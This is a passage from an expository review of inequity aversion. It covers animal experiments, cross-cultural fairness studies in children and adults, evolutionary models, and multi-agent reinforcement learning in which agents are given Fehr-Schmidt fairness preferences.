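The experiment supports the combination over either mechanism alone, but the models leave out other possible explanations. Players stay with randomly assigned partners, so the models do not test partner choice, which could let a generous player leave an ambiguous one. A learned norm of generosity towards one's own people could also produce the pattern, whatever caused the norm to spread. The models also do not depend on culture, because they assume only that successful strategies become more common. Efferson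 and colleagues note, however, that cultural transmission could strengthen the effect by making groups more different.

### Telling group success from private gain

The Maine rules suggest that better evidence would require dated records of who adopted a rule, along with the earnings of early adopters and their neighbours. If a rule spreads through private gain, its first adopters should do better than others in their own group, as the fishermen who used escape holes did. If it benefits only groups that adopt it together, a person who follows it alone should do worse, and most of a group should adopt it at about the same time.

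Even when a whole group adopts a rule, its members may have designed it themselves. To test this, researchers could compare groups that face the same problem, only some of which had contact with a group that had solved it. If the groups without contact find the solution just as often, contact has little effect. If groups copy a rule from prosperous neighbours much more often than from poor ones, the neighbours' success is probably helping the rule to spread.

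Researchers could repeat the interviews in northern Kenya over several decades and record raids, alliances, migration and changes in territory. If group competition spreads norms, peoples with norms of wider cooperation should gain land or members, and the newcomers should adopt those norms. If norms instead become more alike after two peoples make peace and begin to trade, without either gaining at the other's expense, contact would explain the change better.

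## Do other animals object to inequity or to disappointment?

A capuchin that refuses cucumber while her partner eats grapes may be disappointed because she expected a grape herself, and may not mind that her partner has them. Brosnan's hypothesis requires her to compare her food with her partner's. If she is only disappointed, her refusal is not evidence that she has a sense of a fair share.

### Other reasons to refuse

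Researchers have proposed several kinds of disappointment. An animal that sees grapes may expect one and turn down anything worse, which is the food expectation hypothesis. Or it may turn down cucumber because it ate grapes itself shortly before, which psychologists call frustration. In *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017) proposed that the animal is disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given it a grape and chose not to.

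In Brosnan's control trials, the animal could see a grape but no partner got it. She concluded from these trials that the partner's reward mattered. But *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) reports that the capuchins in the original 2003 study also refused significantly more often when grapes went into an empty room than when both monkeys got cucumber. At least some of their refusals therefore had nothing to do with a partner.

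In *Parrots do not show inequity aversion*, Krasheninnikova, Brucks and colleagues (2019) gave the token-exchange test to 28 parrots of four species. Great green macaws returned fewer tokens when their partner got better food than when both birds got the worse food. But they returned about as few in the control, when the experimenter put the better food into an empty compartment. Without this control, the macaws' behavior would probably have been taken as inequity aversion.

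### Food from a person or a machine

Engelmann and colleagues designed an experiment in which the explanations predict different results. A chimpanzee pulled a tool out of an apparatus that held one good and one poor piece of food. Either a person or a machine then put the poor piece within reach and dropped the good piece into a trap. The chimpanzee had to put the tool back to get the poor piece. Just beforehand, a good piece had gone either to a partner on the other side or to the empty place there.

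| Explanation | Person or machine | Partner or empty place |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | No difference | More refusals with a partner |
| Food expectation or frustration | No difference | No difference |
| Social disappointment | More refusals with a person | No difference |

Nine chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo took part. They refused to return the tool in 26.1 per cent of trials when a person handed out the food but in only 2.4 per cent when the machine did. When a person handed out the food, the chimpanzees refused more often if there was no partner, which is the reverse of what inequity aversion predicts. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that a chimpanzee watching another one eat may find it harder to hold back from food.

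The chimpanzees might have been protesting to get the person to behave differently, which would be pointless with a machine. Engelmann and colleagues doubt this because the animals rarely begged or threw the tool. Most dropped it or went to sit in a corner.

The difference between person and machine is large, but each chimpanzee was tested with only one of them, so the comparison is between two very small groups. The evidence on partners is better, because every chimpanzee was tested both with and without one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against inequity aversion in these nine animals than for social disappointment. Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues later tested the social disappointment idea in 12 macaques (*Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*, 2023), and Radovanović and colleagues describe the results as similar.

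### The studies taken together

Most experiments on inequity aversion used only a few animals, so chance could explain many of the disagreements between their results. For *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (2024), Ritov, Völter and colleagues requested the raw data from 30 studies in which an animal could accept or refuse food. They received and analysed data from 23, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. Their co-author Engelmann had proposed the social disappointment hypothesis.

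They estimated how much each condition changed the odds that an animal would refuse. The table converts their estimates into refusal rates for an animal that would otherwise refuse 10 per cent of the time.

| Condition | Compared with | Refusals rise from 10% to | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner gets better food, or the same food for less work | All other conditions | 12.6% | 9.7 to 16.1% |
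| Better food is on show, whether or not a partner gets it | No better food on show | 15.7% | 11.0 to 22.4% |
| Partner is treated better | Better food is on show but no partner gets it | 10.0% | 7.0 to 13.6% |

The first estimate could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09), but the second probably is not (*p* = 0.03). The third comparison isolates the partner's effect, and its estimate is almost exactly zero. Ritov and colleagues conclude that these tasks provide no evidence of inequity aversion in animals. They found much the same result when they included only species that earlier studies had reported as inequity averse, all of which cooperate.

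Only the first comparison was planned before the data were collected, and the other two were exploratory. The average across species is also more precise than the estimate for any one species. For capuchins, the third comparison includes only 30 animals, and the same calculation gives 13.4 per cent, with an interval from 8.7 to 20.3 per cent. So a partner's grape might double a capuchin's refusals or have no effect. The meta-analysis is good evidence against a strong reaction shared by cooperative species, but it cannot exclude a moderate one in capuchins, the species with which the debate began.

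Defenders of the hypothesis can argue that averaging over many experiments could hide a real effect, because animals object to inequity only under certain conditions. Brosnan and de Waal argued in 2014 that animals react only if they have to work for the food and sit close together. Others have added that the animals must be neither too hungry nor too full, and that one food must be much better than the other. Ritov and colleagues analysed only conditions with a task, which addresses the requirement that the animals work. They also reply that hunger and the quality of the food should affect disappointment too, which did show up in the data.

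A more serious limit is that they excluded experiments in which animals work together, which is the situation Brosnan's hypothesis is about. *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game*, one such experiment, found more stress and aggression among macaques that got less than their partner after cooperating than among those that got the same amount. But the macaques could see the larger reward in advance and may have expected to get it.

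### Bonobos

Radovanović and colleagues have since reported evidence of inequity aversion in bonobos, which along with chimpanzees are our closest living relatives. In their first experiment, six bonobos exchanged tokens for carrot or apple while a partner got either the same food or a grape. Buckets of both foods stood in view throughout. The researchers added data from a 2009 study that had used the same procedure, for a total of nine bonobos, 46 pairs and 2,027 trials. The 2009 study had analysed bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans together and found no inequity aversion.

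The odds that a bonobo would return the token were 3.25 times higher when both animals got the same food. A bonobo that refused 5 per cent of the time when both got the same food would refuse about 15 per cent of the time when its partner got grapes. The effect was significant in both the old and the new data when they were analysed separately.

The analysis assumes that unequal pay affects every bonobo equally, whereas Ritov and colleagues allowed the effect to vary between animals. With only nine bonobos, a strong reaction in two or three of them could produce the whole result. Radovanović and colleagues checked for this by leaving out one pair at a time, but each bonobo belonged to several pairs, so this never removed all of one animal's data.

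The researchers acknowledge that the first experiment also does not rule out disappointment. The bonobo watched a person pick up the grape and give it to someone else, and there were no trials with an empty room. They therefore repeated Engelmann's experiment with the same six bonobos, three of which got their food from a person and three from a machine.

These bonobos refused most often when the machine delivered the food and a partner got the better piece. The odds of refusal were about 20 times higher than when the machine delivered food and there was no partner, though with so few animals the true figure could be from about 4 to 100. Social disappointment cannot explain this, because there was no person to be disappointed in.

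Inequity aversion explains only half of the result. It predicts that having a partner should also increase refusals when a person hands out the food. That did not happen here, although it had in the first experiment, where a person handed out all the food. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for this.

Food expectation could also explain the bonobos' behavior. Seeing another bonobo eat a grape may make a bonobo want one more than seeing a grape drop onto an empty table does, even if it doesn't mind its partner getting the grape. Another weakness is that all three bonobos had their sessions with a partner first, because the researchers had to repeat the faulty original sessions with the machine and no partner. This is less of a worry because the faulty sessions gave much the same result. Bonobos are now the best candidate for inequity aversion among the apes,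 but the evidence comes from a handful of animals in one zoo and a few others in earlier work.

If the result holds and chimpanzees really lack the reaction, it also counts against Brosnan's hypothesis, which predicts the reaction in both species because both cooperate in the wild.

### Dogs and dingoes

Comparing species is difficult because a monkey and a raven may understand the same task differently. Comparing dog breeds avoids much of this problem. People bred some dogs, such as border collies and retrievers, to work closely with a handler, and others, such as huskies, to work out of the handler's sight. If inequity aversion evolved together with cooperation, the breeds that work closely with a handler should react more strongly to inequity.

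In *No evidence for a relationship between breed cooperativeness and inequity aversion*, McGetrick, Brucks and colleagues (2020) tested this with 12 dogs of each kind. An experimenter asked each dog for its paw up to 30 times. In one condition the dog and its partner both got sausage each time, and in another only the partner did. In a third, the dog was alone and got nothing, while the experimenter moved a piece of sausage towards the partner's empty place and then put it back in the bowl.

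When unrewarded, dogs of both kinds gave their paw less often beside a rewarded partner than alone. Ritov and colleagues did not find this kind of difference in other animals. They left dogs out of their analysis because most dog studies count how often a dog obeys, not whether it accepts an offer. Dogs therefore provide some of the best remaining evidence of a reaction to a partner's reward. Still, a sausage that another dog eats may be more tempting than one that goes back into the bowl.

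The breeds did not clearly differ in how strongly they reacted. The cooperative breeds kept working longer in general, and many gave their paw all 30 times both when they were rewarded and when they were alone, so it is hard to measure how much more a rewarded partner discouraged them. After unequal treatment, they spent less time eating from a shared bowl with their partner. The other breeds showed no such drop, but they hardly shared the bowl to begin with.

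This is the most direct test of co-evolution so far, and its results neither support nor refute the hypothesis. The groups were small, and breeders selected these dogs for working with people, whereas the test measures how they react to another dog's reward. McGetrick and colleagues also cite a 2016 argument by Brosnan and Bshary that inequity aversion should matter where partners return favours or care about reputation, but not where each helps the other by pursuing its own interest. Herding sheep with a shepherd may be the second kind of cooperation.

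Dogs also seem to react only in some settings. McAuliffe (2021), in *A comparative test of inequity aversion in domestic dogs*, tested 72 dogs and 11 dingoes, which hunt and rear their young together in the wild. An experimenter put food on two plates, and each animal could walk up to its own without having to perform a trained action. The subject found food on its plate for 15 rounds, then none for another 15. In some sessions, an unfamiliar partner kept getting food during those later rounds.

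On average, dogs approached about nine times in the 15 unrewarded rounds and dingoes about six. If they objected to inequity, they should have given up sooner when the partner was eating than in the control sessions, but neither species did, and neither was consistently slower to approach. The dogs were least willing to approach when they had been alone from the start.

McAuliffe also describes an experiment in which dogs and wolves that lived in packs stopped pressing a buzzer when only their partner got food. This is evidence against the idea that dogs acquired the reaction by living with people. But pet dogs did not react in the same task, and nobody yet knows why. The positive results come from tasks in which the animal must act on request. This fits Brosnan's emphasis on work, but the results might also reflect what a trained animal expects from the person giving the order.

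### Parrots and the problem of explaining every result

The other parrots in Krasheninnikova's study gave no better evidence of inequity aversion than the great green macaws. African grey parrots and blue-headed macaws returned just as many tokens when their partner got better food as when both birds got the worse food, and blue-throated macaws returned more in the last session. Heaney, Gray and Taylor (2017), in *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion*, found no reaction in the kea, a New Zealand parrot, even when a bird got nothing while its partner was fed.

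Heaney and colleagues note that kea live in groups but do not seem to cooperate in the wild, so Brosnan's hypothesis predicts their result. Krasheninnikova and colleagues explain their result by noting that the species they tested pair for life and a mate is hard to replace, which is also how Brosnan explained the results in tamarins and cleaner fish.

But ravens and crows also pair for life, and they did react in an exchange test. Krasheninnikova and colleagues suggest that ravens and crows may cooperate with more birds besides their mates, but call this speculation. All six of their blue-throated macaws were males, so none was sitting next to a breeding partner it needed to keep. The pair-bond explanation therefore works only if the whole species lost the reaction, or never evolved it, because mates matter so much.

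The hypothesis therefore attributes the kea's failure to react to too little cooperation, and the other parrots' failure to too much dependence on one mate. Krasheninnikova and colleagues propose testing it on parrots that do not form lifelong pairs, such as eclectus parrots. If those birds also fail to react, dependence on a mate cannot be the whole explanation.

### What remains of Brosnan's hypothesis

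The animal evidence no longer supports the claim that cooperative species in general compare their rewards with a partner's. The earlier contrast between more and less cooperative primates is also much weaker evidence, because it may partly reflect differences in how readily each species gives up food when disappointed.

The idea that animals protect themselves from bad partners is better supported, because it does not depend on the token-exchange test. Capuchins cooperated less with partners that always took the grape, and ravens stopped working with birds that cheated them. Animals could do this without comparing shares. Ritov and colleagues suggest that animals may have expectations about how particular partners should treat them.

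Disappointment could serve much the same purpose as inequity aversion. If the hunter whose partner leaves her three pieces of food out of ten saw all ten, she can be disappointed with three without keeping track of who ate the rest. Social disappointment would even direct her reaction at the right individual, because it is aimed at whoever divided the food. In the token-exchange test, that is the experimenter.

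Disappointment is also simpler, because an animal only has to notice that it could have had something better. To object to inequity in the usual test, it has to track and compare what two individuals receive.

### What remains of the human account

Fehr and Schmidt based their formula on people's choices, so it does not depend on what monkeys do. Experiments in which animals can refuse food do not test it properly, because refusing increases the inequality, as McGetrick and Range point out in *Inequity aversion in dogs* (2018). A fairer test would let the animal reduce its partner's food, as in the experiment where chimpanzees could collapse a table.

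The evidence that individuals compare their rewards with a partner's is also better for people than for other animals. Ritov and colleagues cite human studies, with procedures like the animal ones, in which a partner's better reward had an effect beyond disappointment. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2017) found that children reacted to unequal shares in a social situation but not in a non-social one. Nine chimpanzees behaved the same way in both situations and were concerned only with getting as much as they could for themselves.

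People feel plain disappointment too. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* notes that adults rejected many unequal offers from a computer, even though no other person would have received the larger share. Some of what economists measure as α, the dislike of getting less than others, may therefore be a dislike of getting less than one hoped for.

If other animals lack inequity aversion, it is probably a recent trait that arose among our own ancestors rather than an old one that humans share with capuchins. That would fit Boyd and Richerson's view that human cooperation needs a special explanation, but it would not show that culture is the explanation. Ritov and colleagues suggest that people came to depend on one another unusually heavily, and Baumard and colleagues think that a sense of fairness evolved because people could choose whom to work with. Either process could have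 produced an inherited dislike of unequal shares that no other species has.

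## Is human fairness inherited or learned from one's society?

People may learn to dislike unequal shares from their society in childhood, rather than inherit the dislike. How the two accounts fit together depends on which is true. If people inherit the dislike, cultural norms had an existing motive to build on, because someone who already resents a free rider's larger share needs little persuasion to punish him. If people learn it, fairness is one of the norms that competition between groups may have spread, and α and β measure what a society teaches its members.

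Researchers have compared societies to find out whether fairness is inherited or learned, expecting an inherited trait to appear everywhere and a learned one only in some places. Both expectations can be wrong. People in every society cook, although cooking is learned, and people inherit the ability to tan but need sunlight to do it. The age at which a trait appears and the form it takes are therefore more informative than whether it exists.

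### Treats for two children

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. The children in each pair were of the same sex and similar age, and sat facing each other across an apparatus with two trays. An experimenter put small food treats on the trays, and one child, the actor, chose which of two handles to pull. If the actor pulled the green handle, the trays tipped outwards and each child got the treats on their own side. If the actor pulled the red handle, the trays tipped inwards, all the treats fell into a bowl in the middle, and neither child got any.

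Each actor made 16 decisions. In eight, each child was offered one treat. In the other eight, some actors were offered one treat and the other child four, while the rest were offered four and the other child one. If children refused unequal offers more often than equal ones, Blake and colleagues interpreted this as inequity aversion.

| Where the children lived | Objected to getting less | Objected to getting more |
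|---|---|---|
| Boston, United States | Yes, by age 4 to 6 | Yes, in later childhood |
| Antigonish, Canada | Yes, by age 4 to 6 | Yes, in later childhood |
| Villages near Fort Portal, Uganda | Yes | Yes, in later childhood |
| Dakar, Senegal | Yes | No |
| Villages in Andhra Pradesh, India | Yes | No |
| Villages in San Pedro de Saño, Peru | Yes | No |
| Xculoc, a Maya village in Mexico | Yes, by age 10 | No |

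Blake and colleagues conclude that children everywhere tend to develop a dislike of getting less than others, though culture affects when it appears. They also conclude that culture has a stronger influence on the dislike of getting more than others.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula makes the dislike of being ahead look even more like a social rule. Taking one treat while the other child gets four is worth 1 − 3α, so a child refuses if α is above one-third, a threshold below the average α in Nunnari and Pozzi's pooled estimates. Taking four while the other child gets one is worth 4 − 3β, so a child refuses only if β is above 1.33, and Fehr and Schmidt assumed that nobody's β is that high. A simple dislike of being ahead therefore cannot explain why older children in Boston, Antigonish and Fort Portal threw away four treats. More likely, they were following a rule or wanted the other child and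 the experimenter to see them as fair.

The two refusals also differ in how much the child gives up, which is one treat in one case and four in the other. A child who had learned a single rule of equal shares might well follow it when that meant losing one treat years before following it when that meant losing four. The age gap fits Blake and colleagues' view that different psychological processes support the two dislikes, but it would also fit a single norm.

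The early refusals may have little to do with fairness. Blake and colleagues suggest that children may instead want to keep up with their rivals. A child who gives up one treat to deprive a rival of four gains three relative to that rival but loses one relative to everybody else. On average she gains ground only if she has fewer than four rivals, so the motive makes more sense when there are few competitors. Competition might also explain why the dislike appeared latest in Xculoc, where many of the paired children already knew each other. After seeing this result, Blake and colleagues guessed that children in such a close-knit village may compete less.

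It is less certain that children in the other four places did not mind getting more. On average, each society had only about 62 children making the decisions for each kind of inequality, and their ages spanned as many as twelve years. Warneken, who worked on the study, says in *A focus on fairness* (2015) that people in these societies may come to dislike getting more later, when they are adults and trade more.

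Trade with strangers, one explanation Blake and colleagues consider for the pattern among children, fits their results poorly. Children in Dakar, a city of three million people with an economy based partly on trade and services, did not object to getting more, while children in Ugandan farming villages of about 500 people did. Blake and colleagues note that the Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have promoted Western norms of equality. To check this, researchers would have to test children in Ugandan communities that have similar customs but whose schools have had less contact with Westerners.

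### Bargaining in small-scale societies

Researchers have tested adults in a much wider range of societies. In 1996 Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who farm small forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, and they offered much less than students usually do. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) extended the work to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The players were anonymous, played once, and divided at least a day's wage.

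Students in industrialised countries offer 40 to 50 per cent of the sum on average. In the small-scale societies, average offers ranged from about 25 per cent to nearly 60 per cent. Differences in experimental method are unlikely to explain the spread, because the same researcher, Henrich, obtained average offers of 26 per cent from the Machiguenga, 34 per cent from Mapuche farmers in Chile and 48 per cent from students in Los Angeles.

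Responders differed even more. The Machiguenga, Quichua, Tsimane, Aché and Kazakhs together refused only 1 of 21 offers of a fifth or less, while Hadza foragers in Tanzania refused 9 of 21. An offer of a fifth is the same division as one treat against four, and children in all seven of Blake's societies were more likely to refuse that division than an equal one. Choosing the five societies where almost nobody refused anything exaggerates the contrast, and adults may be less willing to refuse part of a day's wage than children are to refuse a treat. Still, this is the best evidence that a dislike of getting less is either not universal or easy for a society to suppress.

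The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above half almost as often as offers below half. No value of β that Fehr and Schmidt allow would lead someone to refuse an offer above half. A responder who accepts 12 tokens out of 20 ends up 4 ahead, so accepting is worth 12 − 4β to her, which is at least 8, while refusing is worth 0. A local norm about accepting large gifts might explain the refusals. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, which covers 1,762 adults in 15 populations, reports that people in several populations were willing to punish excessive generosity.

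Henrich and colleagues found that a player's sex, age, education and relative wealth did not predict offers once they accounted for the player's society. Society explained about 12 per cent of the variation in offers, which is close to the range for attitudes in different countries. If we treat that 12 per cent as a rough estimate of *F*, the between-group share of variation, generosity would spread only if its advantage between groups were at least about seven times its disadvantage within them.

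Offers were higher where people traded more and where making a living depended more on cooperating with people outside the family. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who need large crews of non-relatives, made the highest average offers. Machiguenga families are almost entirely self-sufficient and made some of the lowest.

### Markets and community size

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) reports a second round of experiments, with 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new. Henrich and his team used the ultimatum game and two others. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. In the third-party punishment game, an onlooker can pay to punish the player who divides the money. For example, the first player might keep 18 of 20 tokens and give away 2. An onlooker with 10 tokens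 could then spend 2 of them to take 6 from the first player. The onlooker loses nothing through the low offer, but envy may still play some part, since she has 10 tokens and the first player has 18.

The team measured how much each community depended on markets by the share of its calories that people bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. That share ranged from 0% among the Hadza to 100% in Accra and rural Missouri.

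| Game | Average offers across populations | Rise in offer when a community buys 20 points more of its calories |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 26 to 47% | 3.4 points |
| Ultimatum | 25 to 51% | 2.0 points |
| Third-party punishment | 20 to 43% | 2.2 points |

Reliance on markets accounted for about half of the variation between populations in average dictator offers. A dictator always starts ahead, so in Fehr and Schmidt's terms the game measures β. Like the experiments with children, dictator offers suggest that the willingness to give up an advantage varies between societies. Muslims and Christians also made higher offers than people with local religions or none, but this difference disappeared when the analysis controlled for continent.

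According to Henrich, markets spread along with norms of fairness towards strangers, because trade works better when people expect strangers to treat them decently. The correlation between markets and fairness would look the same if societies that already treated strangers fairly found it easier to trade. The Au and the Sursurunga, both of Papua New Guinea, also made relatively high offers although they bought little of their food, so people can learn to be generous without markets. Money and anonymity probably make people think of the rules for dealing with strangers, so a low offer does not mean that the Hadza or the Tsimane are unfair to people they know.

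People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers. Before learning the actual offer, responders and onlookers said which offers they would punish. The team estimated that the most common answer was to punish no offer, even one of nothing, in a community of 50, and to punish any offer below half in a community of 5,000. Henrich argues that gossip can keep people in line in a small community but not in a large one, which therefore has to rely more on people willing to punish others at a loss to themselves.

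This result is hard to reconcile with the mismatch hypothesis. If people were fair to strangers because they mistakenly applied habits from life in small bands, those who still live in small communities should be at least as fair as everyone else, but they made lower offers and rarely punished. Even so, the least generous population gave an anonymous stranger about a quarter of the money on average, though the dictator could have kept it all.

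### Punishing the people who contribute

Industrialised societies also differ, in ways that show people can use punishment against cooperation. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play the four-player public goods game with 20 tokens each. The same four people played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the punishment rounds, a player could spend one token to take three from another player, who did not learn who had punished them.

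Students in every city punished free riders, meaning people who gave less than they did, and the differences between cities in this punishment were only weakly significant. But some students also punished people who had given as much as they had or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but in Muscat and Athens it was about as harsh as the punishment of free riders.

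Inequity aversion cannot explain why a free rider would punish a contributor. If the free rider has 44 tokens and the contributor has 24, spending one token to take three from the contributor leaves them with 43 and 21, so the gap grows from 20 to 22. Revenge explains it better. Across all the cities combined, students who had lost tokens to punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. They could not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. In the later model of Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's theory, this kind of retaliation stopped coordinated punishment from spreading.

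Antisocial punishment also reduced cooperation. The more of it there was, the less people contributed and the less free riders raised their contributions after being punished. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29 per cent of the tokens in the least cooperative city to 90 per cent in the most cooperative. In some cities punishment did not raise contributions at all.

Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* describes a commentary in which Gintis linked low levels of it to democracy, but it was also rare among students in Chengdu, China. Since all the participants were students of similar age and class, demographic differences probably don't explain the variation. Students may have learned different norms about who is entitled to punish, or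 learned from experience that people who punish them are usually hostile.

### Would selection keep a dislike of inequity?

Refusing a small share leaves a person worse off, and comparing societies cannot show how an inherited dislike of inequity would have survived selection despite this. In *Inequity Aversion and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Ahmed and Karlapalem (2014) simulated a population in which this dislike affects whom an agent works with, not which offers it accepts.

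Each agent in the model either always cooperates or always defects. It also has a sensitivity to inequity, λ, from 0 to 5. When its turn comes, it looks at a few others, typically eight, and picks the one whose total payoff so far is closest to its own. Agents with payoffs *r*₁ and *r*₂ then play with probability

e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂) × |*r*₁ − *r*₂|)

so they are less likely to play if their payoffs differ more or if they are more sensitive. When the cost of cooperating is 0.45 of the benefit, two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0.45 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 1.45 and leaves the cooperator with nothing.

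Everyone begins a generation with nothing, so cooperators cannot avoid defectors at first. But when a defector has just exploited a cooperator, the chance that they would play again is 0.3 per cent if both have a λ of 2, and 75 per cent if both have a λ of 0.1. Two cooperators who have each been exploited once still have nothing, so they will certainly play if they pick each other, and each will earn 1. Sensitive cooperators therefore end up working together without remembering what anyone did.

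At the end of each generation, the model repeatedly draws two agents at random and copies the richer one, with occasional mutations. Starting from 10 per cent, cooperators rose to at least 75 per cent for long periods. When nearly everyone cooperates, tolerant cooperators earn slightly more than sensitive ones because they turn down fewer games. Average sensitivity therefore drifts down until defectors can invade, which ended these periods. Cooperation recovers when mutation produces a few sensitive cooperators. Cooperation was steadier when agents could play only with neighbours on a grid, but in both versions it disappeared if the cost was at least half the benefit.

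Ahmed and Karlapalem see this as support for Brosnan's hypothesis, and it does show that the dislike can benefit the agents that have it through partner choice. But the model assumes that every agent can see exactly how much the others have earned. It also leaves out differences in luck and skill. If some cooperators were richer through luck, others would avoid them as if they had cheated. The agents also avoid poorer partners just as much as richer ones, which doesn't fit Brosnan and de Waal's idea of giving up an advantage to keep a partner. Copying the richer agent could stand for having more children or for payoff-biased imitation, so the model is equally compatible with an inherited dislike and a learned one.

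### Three explanations and their difficulties

On one view, fairness is entirely a learned norm, and people inherit only a psychology for learning norms, which Chudek and colleagues think includes some default expectations. This view is the best explanation for the range of offers, the refusal of generous offers in New Guinea and the punishment of contributors. It is a weaker explanation for why children in seven very different places all came to refuse the smaller share. If societies can teach almost any rule about shares, at least one of the seven might have taught children to accept less. Defenders can answer that competition between groups had already removed such rules, but then both universal and local norms would count as support for the theory.

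Another view is that people are fair because unfair people lose their partners. This fits the link between fairness and markets, since traders who offer poor terms lose customers to competitors. It also explains low offers in small communities, if people there seldom choose partners among strangers. But it does not easily explain why a child would refuse four treats when the other child would get only one. By refusing, she may be showing that she will not exploit anyone, as Blake and colleagues suggest, but she also deprives the other child of her only treat. Punishing high contributors is even harder to explain this way, because they are the best partners available.

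Blake and colleagues' results fit best with a third view, in which people everywhere come to dislike getting less and some societies also teach them to dislike getting more. The student experiments are roughly consistent with this view, since students in every city punished free riders, who end up with more than the others. The view does not require that we inherited the dislike of getting less from our common ancestor with capuchins, and the animal evidence gives little reason to believe that we did. It is also compatible with the other two views. Richerson and colleagues say that the proposed explanations of human cooperation are mostly compatible. Partner choice could have favoured an inherited dislike that local norms then strengthened or restrained.

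The adults who accepted almost any offer are the main problem for this third view. Blake and colleagues tested no children from societies of foragers, herders or forest farmers, so Machiguenga and Tsimane children would make a good test. If at age eight they refuse one treat when another child would get four, but accept such offers as adults, their society has probably taught them to accept less. If they never refuse, the dislike of getting less is not universal either.

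## AI agents that compare their rewards with others'

Researchers can write a dislike of inequity into an artificial agent's goals and see what changes, whereas with a child or a monkey they have to infer the dislike from behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that tries actions and receives a numerical reward for some of them. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that have earned the most reward over time.

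### Why self-interested learners fail

Agents that learn only from their own rewards tend not to cooperate when free riding is rewarded immediately and does its damage later. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, using two games in which five agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they eat.

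In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if the water supplying it is clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the water, and at the start there is too much for any apples to grow. Some agents have to leave the field to clean, while the others can stay and eat.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. An empty spot has a 5 per cent chance per step of growing a new apple if at least three remain nearby, 0.5 per cent if only one remains, and no chance if none remain. The group does best if everyone leaves some apples uneaten, but each agent earns more right away by eating whatever it can reach.

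In both games, agents have the usual reason to free ride, and the consequences are hard to learn. An agent gets its reward as soon as it eats an apple, but the shortage comes many steps later, after all five agents have done many other things, so agents rarely learn to connect the two through trial and error. The self-interested agents failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either game.

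### Comparing rewards over time

Hughes and colleagues gave some agents Fehr and Schmidt's two dislikes. The original formula compares payoffs at the end of a game, whereas these agents eat their apples at different moments. If they compared only the current step, an agent that had just eaten would be ahead of everyone for an instant, even if all five ate equally often. Each agent therefore has a running total that fades with time:

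*eⱼ*(*t*) = γλ × *eⱼ*(*t* − 1) + *rⱼ*(*t*)

Here *rⱼ*(*t*) is what agent *j* earns at step *t*, and γλ is a number below 1 that sets how slowly the total fades. All the agents can see one another's totals. Agent *i* then learns from this adjusted reward instead of from its apples alone:

*uᵢ*(*t*) = *rᵢ*(*t*) − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*eⱼ*(*t*) − *eᵢ*(*t*), 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*eᵢ*(*t*) − *eⱼ*(*t*), 0)

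The best results came with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05, whereas Nunnari and Pozzi's pooled averages for people are 0.467 and 0.331. Even a β of 0.05 matters, because the agent incurs the penalty again at every step until the total has faded. Suppose the total shrinks by a tenth per step, and one agent eats an apple while the others eat nothing. That agent's penalties are 0.05, then 0.045 and so on, and add up to 0.5, half the apple's value. Over the same period, each onlooker with an α of 5 loses 12.5 points.

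### Which dislike helped in which game

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of getting more | Large improvement, with two of the five agents regularly cleaning | Small improvement when all five agents have it |
| Dislike of getting less | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one agent has it |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can shrink its lead by cleaning, because that grows apples for the others. Agents learn this quickly by trial and error. In Harvest, an agent has to hold back instead, and whether that narrows its lead depends on where the apples are at that moment, so an agent can't reliably learn restraint from the penalty for being ahead.

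The dislike of getting less than others works through punishment. Any agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. In Harvest, agents that had fallen behind fined the ones eating too fast as they did it, and the fined agents learned to eat less. Fehr and Schmidt's condition for punishment may explain why one enforcer was enough. In a group of five, a lone enforcer with an α of 5 punishes if it gives up less than about 0.21 points for each point it takes away, and here it gives up only 0.02. Fines did not help in Cleanup because they do not make cleaning more attractive.

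When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared in both games. This supports their explanation that comparing rewards helps because it immediately penalizes an agent for an action whose damage comes later.

Both solutions have weaknesses. In Harvest, the group lost a huge amount of reward to fines, much as people do in some laboratory games with punishment. The solution in Cleanup avoids this waste, but most of the group has to dislike getting more than others, because free riders can exploit the agents that clean. Fehr and Schmidt found the same weakness when they showed that a single selfish player can stop everyone from giving.

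The experiment also doesn't explain where the preference came from. The researchers wrote it into the agents and chose the α and β that gave the strongest results. A single agent that polices Harvest loses points every time it fines another agent, while its neighbours, who are second-order free riders, collect the apples it has saved. If agents that earned more points left more copies, the enforcer could easily die out.

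### Selecting and varying the preference

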